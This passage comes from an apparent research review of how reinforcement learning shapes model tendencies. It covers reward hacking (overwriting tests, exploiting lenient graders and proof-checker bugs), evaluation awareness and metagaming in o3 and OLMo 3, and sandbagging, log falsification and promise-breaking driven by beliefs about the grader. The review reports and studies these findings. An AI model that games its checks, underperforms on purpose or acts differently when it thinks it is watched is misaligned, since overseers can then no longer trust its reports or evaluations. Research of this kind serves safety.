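*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied the opposite case, in which models can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the training environment. It trained models in four such environments without telling them to exploit the flaws. When the reward for compliance depended on context, models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. When an automatic metric graded their text, they learned to copy passages that raised the score. They altered the score when the environment left it exposed, and when they assessed their own answers, they claimed to be correct too often.

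Ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved while these habits spread, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. The habits carried over to other tasks in what the study calls "structured but limited ways". They also passed to student models that learned by imitating a capable teacher. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement were harder to remove than those learned through imitation. The contrast in Cho and colleagues' results therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning generally leaves a model's tendencies unchanged.

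If the covariance argument is right, the two studies are compatible. Giving in to a harmful request doesn't help a model solve an equation, but changing an exposed score directly raises its reward. The cleanest test of this explanation is to keep the model and the problems the same and change only the checker. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with puzzles about trains.

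Each puzzle describes some trains and identifies which of them go east. The model has to find the rule, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. A weak checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A strict checker gives all the trains and cars new names and applies the answer again, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

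Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. In the copy trained with the weak checker, scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak checker's score kept rising while the strict one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The copy trained with the strict checker never developed a gap between the two scores. The experiment had one run per checker and used one type of puzzle, but the task is close to scientific induction, which requires finding a general law rather than listing past measurements.

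### Which flaws training exploits

The reweighting formula roughly predicts when an exploit will spread. Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time and overwriting the tests always succeeds, but before training the model overwrites them only once in a thousand attempts. With β = 0.1, the optimal model overwrites the tests 29% of the time, and with β = 0.05 it does so 99% of the time. If honest work succeeds 95% of the time instead, the optimal model at β = 0.1 overwrites the tests less than 0.2% of the time. Exploits should therefore spread mostly on hard problems, and only in models that try them at least occasionally.

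*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) shows how much a model's starting tendency matters. The model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. It can cheat by editing the problem file to change the target, or by editing the test file to accept any answer. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. In 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. After further reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated in 96% of its attempts, while a Llama model of similar size still hardly ever did. When the researchers removed the solutions that cheated and repeated the training with the same flawed test, the Qwen model's cheating stayed near zero. A model can thus fail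 to exploit a flaw in its training environment until it is fine-tuned on a few examples of cheating.

The type of error matters too. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one model reached 72.0% on MATH500 even when the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without any errors. But a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" brought a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks down from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model could learn to exploit this error because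 the same word always triggered it, which isn't possible with random errors. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence covers a narrow range of models.

Such a failure may not be visible in the training record. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Reward rises by ten points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and right falls from 45% to 42%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no amount of data from the same checker can reveal this, because the record would look the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. Detecting it requires independent information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

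They also work out when the wrong share grows, for an idealised checker that never rejects a right answer. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which the weights would have to move to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely, and q for the wrong share among accepted answers. That share grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and increases with q, so cheating tends to reinforce itself. The first term is positive if the same change in the weights that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours cheating over right answers. If it is negative enough, it stops the growth in cheating.

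### Proof checkers, tests, simulators and graders

A formal proof checker leaves the least to exploit of any checker used in science. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement it was given. But someone still has to translate the intended problem into that statement, and other software has to report the kernel's result correctly. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five sets and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 with machine-checked evidence of a defect. Many warnings concern Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives zero.

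A theorem with contradictory assumptions is trivial, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that had passed a check of its meaning, although its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

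The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, to a bug that let a proof command report success without a full check. They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any such loophole that increases reward. This warning goes beyond the evidence, since six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models never found an easier loophole.

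Unit tests leave larger gaps because they try a program on only a limited set of inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that was tested on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of code repairs. For 28.5% of those tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Training environments can also leak the answer. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model training on code repairs increasingly searched the repository's history for later versions, which contained the official fix. The flaw was unintentional, and the developers had to remove the later versions from the training environments.

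Programs that compare a final answer with a known one usually err by rejecting correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such programs recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, often because the answer was written in an unexpected form. This error leaves good attempts unrewarded but gives the model little reward for cheating.

Language models used as graders are more dangerous because they tend to accept too much, and a model can learn which outputs they will accept. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. Developers often depend on such graders when they train models to write hypotheses, literature reviews and research plans, because these tasks have no simple answer to compare against.

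The survey's categories don't include simulators, but the same distinction applies to them. If a program that predicts protein stability ignores the tendency of some proteins to clump, it will make the same mistake every time, and training could steer a model towards designs that score well in the simulation but clump in a test tube. A second simulator with different weaknesses, or real measurements on a sample of designs, could provide the audit that Moya and colleagues call for. Simulated laboratories like those in *Openhagen Worlds* avoid part of the problem because the program that creates the data also has the true answer.

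### How far exploits carry

Khalifa and colleagues also gave their cheating models the programming problems in HumanEval, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% in one Qwen model and from 4% to 41% in another, after imitation and reinforcement learning together. The models also cheated in a different way, writing the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their programs. They had apparently learned a broader tendency than the particular trick that worked in training. When the researchers penalised cheating during reinforcement learning, the rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%, which suggests that the reward for cheating caused much of the rise.

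Both tasks involve writing code and passing tests, though, and the effect weakens on tasks less like those used in training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on exploitable coding tasks. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new coding problems that can be passed only by cheating. It rose only slightly on a set of repository repairs and on short writing tasks with crude grading rules, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful".

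In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) looked for much broader effects. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using instructions that described the possible exploits. They combined results from several tests of bad conduct into one score. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the model's own trading programme. This comes close to instrumental behaviour, since the model would gain influence that its task doesn't require. The combined score rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat.

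The increase nearly disappeared when the models were told during training that cheating was acceptable, although they still learned to cheat. The reward for the exploit was the same in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the broader change. Jose and Stastny attribute the change to an association the model already has between cheating and bad character. Training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable didn't break that association. Models trained on the documents came to describe cheating favourably, but after learning to cheat they behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on them.

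These broader effects don't always appear. Larger open models trained on more varied coding exploits, without hints, learned to cheat often but still scored close to zero on similar tests of bad conduct. One of them later faced an unfamiliar timed task where taking more processors than allowed would help it. It cheated more as training went on, but mostly by preparing its results in advance rather than by taking extra processors.

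## Studies that follow situational awareness through training

In most of the experiments on tendencies, researchers designed the training tasks, often with a deliberate flaw. The checkpoints that developers save while training ordinary models provide another kind of evidence. If researchers run the same tests on an early and a late checkpoint, any real difference comes from the training in between. Both checkpoints have the same size and pretraining, which matters because larger models tend to recognise tests better, as *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found across several model families.

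The most complete results are for OpenAI's o3 and the open model OLMo 3. The main measure for both models is what they write in their reasoning, so it misses anything a model recognises but does not mention.

### o3 before its safety training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. This part aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

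The checkpoints took alignment tests, which put a model in a situation where it could gain something by behaving badly. The tests came from an earlier project by the two organisations on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Schoen and Nitishinskaya look closely at five of them:

- In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model privately fills in a survey that will determine what it can do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The test is whether it changes its answers.
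- In Sandbagging QA, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will have an unwelcome result, such as blocking its deployment. The test is whether it underperforms on purpose.
- In Impossible Coding Task, the model may falsely claim to have finished a job that nobody could finish.
- In Log Falsification, the model has strong instructions to pursue a goal and may hide a reading that exceeds a required limit.
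- In Prisoner's Dilemma, the model plays a repeated game in which it may deceive the other player to score more.

On the full set of alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of attempts early in the run and 20.6% late in the run, although the training contained no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero throughout on capability tests, which were hard engineering problems, so the model had not simply started to call everything an alignment test.

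A broader kind of reasoning, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, did increase on both kinds of test. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how its work is graded or overseen, although the task's scenario doesn't mention this. The reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or can't tell training from testing. In one attempt at the impossible coding task, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. In the survey test, it considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets of answers.

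The model acted on some of this reasoning. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), another Apollo researcher, says the late checkpoint regularly searched the files it had been given for the script that graded it. It also often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before.

The reasoning could be hard to read. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common during training and increasingly referred to overseers outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after reading extensively by hand, so a search for words like "test" would have missed part of the change.

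### Length, incentives and ability

Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer, and a model that writes more has more chances to mention its grader. But in Log Falsification, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so length can't explain that increase.

The researchers also varied the incentive in Sandbagging QA. In the original version, they told the model that it was taking a test and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the altered version, scoring below that threshold would block it. Talk about evaluation increased significantly during training only in the original version, and this held under many definitions of such talk. Both versions mention a test and a deployment, so those words alone can't explain the increase. In the original version, answering well conflicts with being deployed,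 which gives the model a dilemma to reason about.

According to a footnote in the version on OpenAI's alignment blog, the model did not get significantly better at telling records of tests from records of real use when researchers asked it directly. However, it raised the subject of testing far more often after training. This suggests that training changed the model's tendency to mention tests more than its ability to recognise them.

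Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in training runs more recent than o3's. OpenAI saw more reasoning about reward when it gave extra capability training to models that had already been through safety training, though it did not study this in depth. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to break task rules became more frequent during a later training run.

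### Whether the model behaved differently

In the survey test, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and stayed high throughout, with no significant net change. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate also stayed high or rose.

Falsifying the copy is a way to obtain upgrades, so the survey result is evidence about instrumental behaviour. Situational awareness increased during this training but this measure of instrumental behaviour did not, so the two can change separately. The evidence is limited because the rate of falsification started high, which left it little room to rise, and because the earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning.

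Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model taking on a malicious persona. They also ran some of the tests other researchers had used to show broad misconduct in models trained to cheat, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. As far as they could observe, successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training tasks. This fits Jose and Stastny's finding that bad conduct spread only in runs where the model had learned to cheat.

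The evidence is less clear on how much the remarks about testing affect what a model does next. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed such remarks and less often when they inserted them. Other researchers made similar edits to the reasoning of eight open models and found only small changes in the models' answers. The effect may occur only in some models or some kinds of test.

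### What alignment training changed

OpenAI gave o3 alignment training before releasing it. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released model on the three tests for which Schoen and Nitishinskaya give figures. Each figure is a percentage of attempts.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
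|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1 | 58.3 | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Log Falsification | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest why alignment training doesn't reliably remove metagaming. A model can pass that training by working out what its graders want, without caring about users or about OpenAI's written rules. If it guesses wrong, correcting the guess may be easier than learning to reason from different motives.

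The apparent success of Log Falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or it may still reason about its graders without writing this down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can respond to signs of testing without mentioning them. They trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in situations that looked like tests. They then suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning. A 7.0% gap in type hint use between test-like and ordinary situations remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%.

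Metagaming appears to be rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models. Reviewers looked only at cases that had already been flagged, so they may have missed some. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment.

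### OLMo 3 from pretraining onwards

OpenAI's checkpoints aren't public, and the study of them begins partway through training. By contrast, OLMo 3's developers published checkpoints from every stage and much of the training data. Two versions of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also allow an unusually clean test of longer reinforcement learning. According to their published descriptions, versions 3 and 3.1 share the same pretraining and the same data at every later stage, but version 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that mentions of being tested were nearly twice as frequent in version 3.1's output as in version 3's.

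In June 2026, two other researchers traced this tendency throughout training. They used 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and sampled eight responses to each. A language model then judged whether the reasoning in each response explicitly mentioned that the situation might be a test.

At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, about 1.2% of the readable reasoning contained remarks showing situational awareness. The rate rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning and fell sharply with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. It rose again with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Between the first and last of ten checkpoints from that final stage, the rate grew by a factor of about 1.5 on average across five sets of prompts. On Fortress, the most realistic set and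 the one with the fewest such remarks, it grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

The 1.2% figure understates how much the model had picked up before these later stages. In the same study, the released base model, the version before any fine-tuning, had an average rate of about 15%. A reader who tested the checkpoints in between found that most of this increase came with the long-document training data. If that is right, the model learned much of the habit from text, before it received any reward.

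Training data written by other models explains much of the next rise. The researchers took 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the supervised fine-tuning data and the DPO data, and checked whether the answers mentioned testing. In the fine-tuning data, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and 21% of them did. A model trained to imitate those answers will learn to mention testing too.

The fall during DPO is harder to explain. The preferred answers, written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, contained such remarks 8% of the time, and the rejected answers, from a much smaller Qwen model, 1.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because 8% is lower than the 21% in the earlier data. But DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified model where each answer either has a remark or doesn't, independently of everything else, the best solution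 is

new odds = old odds × [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ]^(1/β)

where p is the rate in preferred answers, q the rate in rejected ones, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With p = 0.08 and q = 0.016, the bracket is about 5.3, so the remarks should become more common. Real DPO changes whole answers, and some other difference between the two Qwen models' writing may have pushed the rate down. Nobody has established what it was.

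No similar analysis exists for reinforcement learning, because the developers haven't released the attempts the model made during that stage. The rise in situational awareness during reinforcement learning, which is the most relevant one here, therefore remains unexplained.

The judge also counted a fairly wide range of remarks, including "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which a model might reasonably write about a user who is trying to trick it. Suspecting a user is different from suspecting that AI researchers have invented the whole situation, so part of the increase in OLMo 3 may be greater suspicion of users.

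The model was modestly more likely to refuse in attempts that mentioned a test than in attempts that didn't. The researchers compared attempts at the same Fortress question because prompts that look like tests often also deserve a refusal. The gap generally grew during reinforcement learning, though it varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

### What a model represents and what it writes

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also tested OLMo 3 at each stage, but with 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty. Each model answered every prompt three times. The table shows how often a judge found any sign of awareness in the answers.

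| Stage completed | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In this study, the larger model shows no fall after DPO, so the sharp fall in the June study may be specific to harmful requests or to that study's judge. The larger model shows a rise in the last stage in both studies. The smaller model's rise could be due to chance.

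However, nearly all the signs were weak or ambiguous. In the larger model, the judge found explicit awareness or a deliberate change of strategy in 0.53% of answers after pretraining and 0.13% at the end of training. On these prompts, training made vague hints more common, but not clear statements.

Heidari and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity while it processed 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair describing a real user and the other an evaluator. They used the average difference between the paired recordings as a direction for sorting new prompts into tests and ordinary conversations. At the best layer, this direction ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The distinction was already present after pretraining, became clearer with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the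 same. This matches the o3 footnote, since in both models later training changed the model's output much more than its ability to distinguish tests.

The internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found that different measures of evaluation awareness are barely correlated. A tenfold rise in written remarks about tests therefore doesn't mean that a model's awareness has risen tenfold.

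### Why the reasoning increases

Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming is useful for earning reward in many different tasks. If it is, outcome-based training will strengthen it like any habit that goes with success. The advantage needn't be large. A rise from 2% to 20.6% multiplies the odds by about 12.7. If metagaming grew that much on the training tasks, then under the reweighting formula it would have to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points at β = 0.1, but only 2.5 points at β = 0.01.

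Successful reward hacking stayed very rare, so the benefit probably didn't come mainly from cheating. Thinking about the grader can also help honest work. For example, a programmer who imagines the hidden tests will handle more unusual inputs. One researcher suspects that models develop this habit mostly when a checker accepts only some valid solutions, so they have to guess which form will pass.

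A pattern that becomes more common during training isn't necessarily useful, though. During the same o3 run, the word "overshadow" went from almost never appearing in the model's reasoning to appearing about once every 360 words. Schoen and Nitishinskaya associate this word with degenerate reasoning, and it's hard to see how it could help solve a problem. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a mannerism much more common, and some of the talk about graders may have spread the same way.

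Another explanation is imitation. Models have trained on a great deal of text about AI tests, and some have also trained on other models' answers that already mention possible testing. The OLMo 3 data supports this for supervised fine-tuning, but imitation can't explain everything. The extra weeks of reinforcement learning in OLMo 3.1 added no new examples to copy, and the o3 run had no alignment tasks. In a short training run that Hobbhahn describes, remarks about evaluation became more common even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned it before training began.

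A third account combines these two. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess a study's purpose and may lead them to behave as they think the experimenter wants. On this account, a model can detect such cues because it learned about graders and alignment tests in pretraining, and reinforcement learning strengthens the guesses that score well. The account requires neither a misaligned goal nor a desire for reward, so it is compatible with Turner's view.

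The main alternative to the demand-characteristics account is scheming, in which a model already has a goal and thinks about tests to protect it. The demand-characteristics account seems to fit most of the o3 run better, because the reasoning often ends at what the grader will reward and mentions no further aim. It fits Sandbagging QA less well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the released o3's deliberate underperformance seems at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities, and that it persisted when researchers changed many details of the test.

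### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could remove text about AI training and testing from the pretraining data and then apply the same reinforcement learning. If metagaming still emerged at the same rate, imitation and demand characteristics would both be less plausible explanations, since both depend on the model knowing about AI training and testing. Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with all the grading rules stated and the other with some requirements left unstated. If metagaming grows because it is useful, it should increase mainly in the second copy.

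Researchers could test for scheming by convincing a model that nobody is grading it. If the demand-characteristics account is right, the model will reason less about graders, and the behaviour that depended on that reasoning will fade. A scheming model would still have its goal, and might pursue it more openly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on checkpoints from the same o3 run. They changed what the model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed to match. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned the model on invented articles and textbooks that presented the grader's preferences as fact, because the model might have recognised a test if the prompt had stated them.

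The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint with opposite beliefs about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. One copy believed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that the leadership wants honesty. The other believed that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

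| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader's preferences than the earlier checkpoint's did. The late checkpoint might simply absorb false beliefs more easily, so the researchers ran similar experiments on coding style that compared pairs of authorities drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

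This is strong evidence that talk about graders is not only imitation or a verbal habit. It also challenges Turner, who does not expect models to develop a general preference for reward over the task. In at least one transcript, which the researchers selected, the model chose reward over the task. The user asked for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

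The experiment doesn't settle whether the model has a lasting goal. Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking both for a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and for one that uses it to protect some other aim. A model that has only learned a habit of satisfying graders would behave the same way. The researchers also stress that a model may seek reward in tasks that resemble training but not in ordinary conversation.

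Other developers have seen similar signs. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

### The missing link to science

Neither o3 nor OLMo 3 was trained only on science. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the mixture of tasks in o3's run, so outsiders can't tell whether the habit came from mathematics with exact answers, programming with hidden tests or tasks with looser grading. The mixture matters a lot if the habit grows because it is useful, since a model gains little from thinking about its grader when the checker is sound.

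Researchers could test this directly with OLMo 3. Starting from its published DPO checkpoint, they could train one copy on checkable mathematics and science alone and another on the original mixture, for the same number of steps, and give both copies the 444 prompts and the promise-breaking test at regular intervals. If the copy trained only on mathematics and science showed no rise, the rise seen so far would have come from the other tasks.

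## Measurements of goal pursuit in finished models

Few developers publish checkpoints, so most research on goal pursuit uses finished models. The main difficulty is separating pursuit from skill.

### Effort as a share of ability

Everitt and colleagues deal with this by predicting how well a model would do if it used all the skill it has shown elsewhere. Let R be the model's average score on a task, R₀ the average score from random actions, and R_c the predicted score if the model used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is then

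GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

A value of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model with limited abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

In the simplest task, the model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and must build the highest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 1 centimetre for a single reading, 0.5 for the average of four and 0.2 for the average of 25.

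To test how well a model measures, the researchers first ask it only for the height of one block. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, a program adds errors to the true heights, similar to those the model made, and picks the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of these towers is R_c. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. A tower of two random blocks averages 16 centimetres, and the tallest possible tower is 18. If R_c is 17.8 and the model's real towers average 17.2, they beat the random average by 1.2 centimetres, while the simulated towers beat it by 1.8. The model's goal-directedness is therefore 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

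Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the height was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by far less than the error of a single reading. In a run on a simpler task, the same model took ten readings, eight of them on the two blocks that had looked tallest at first, and built the best possible tower.

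Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but when it also had to work out which towers to build, it did no better than the other models, so its goal-directedness was lower.

Conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its predicted score.

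The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order also matched how willing the models were to rebuild a tower that had collapsed partway, which is close to the persistence in Soares's argument. This suggests a fairly general trait, at least within block puzzles.

The measure can also make a model look more goal-directed than it is. If the model doesn't use its full ability on the short measuring task, its predicted score will be too low. Developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results leave out the kind of model that outcome-based training has shaped most. Surge AI's researchers believe that office training taught goal-directed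 execution, which should raise scores on this measure, but they didn't use it.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether having a goal would explain what a system does, without assuming that anybody has given it one. Any behaviour is optimal for some reward, such as a reward for making exactly those moves, so they focus on sparse rewards, which attach to only a few situations or moves. Reaching a rare reward usually takes several steps that earn nothing by themselves, so a system that does this well is probably looking ahead.

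One version of their measure compares two ways in which a pattern of behaviour π might have come about:

G(π) = P(π | near-optimal for a random sparse reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which of the two produced the behaviour. If the training data contains equal numbers of examples from each and the classifier gives the first a probability of 0.8, G is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

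They tested this in 10,000 randomly generated toy worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Every state had an action that left it unchanged, and the most informative single feature was how often the behaviour used that action. Behaviour that the classifier rated as goal-directed used it less often and kept more states within reach. This resembles the theorems by Turner and colleagues on keeping options open, though the worlds were far simpler than anything a language model faces.

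Their test on a language model is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics solutions. For some copies, the training signal came from one random token in each solution, and for the others it came from every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, and it still worked on copies trained on another set of mathematics problems. The sparse training signal therefore has a detectable effect on internal activity, but the experiment doesn't establish that the sparsely trained copies pursue goals more than the others do.

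A weak chess player who tries very hard to win would score low on Xu and Rivera's measure, because the player's moves are far from optimal, but high on Everitt and colleagues' measure, which allows for the lack of skill. However, only Xu and Rivera's approach could detect a goal that nobody put in the prompt, so it is more relevant to goals that persist across tasks, if researchers can make it work on large models.

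### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A third approach looks at how models fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a confused one should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these with a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 1.0 and a model's answers average 0.8, with a variance of 0.06. The squared bias is 0.04, so the total error is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 and the incoherence is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. A second model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 has less than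 half the error but a higher incoherence, 0.75.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included graduate science questions, software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the decomposition based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For software repairs, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

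Models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Longer reasoning may not cause the incoherence, since a model may reason for longer on attempts where it wavers between answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

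Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

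Averaging several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts. In the first example above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.015 and the incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. An agent acting in the world often can't average attempts, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

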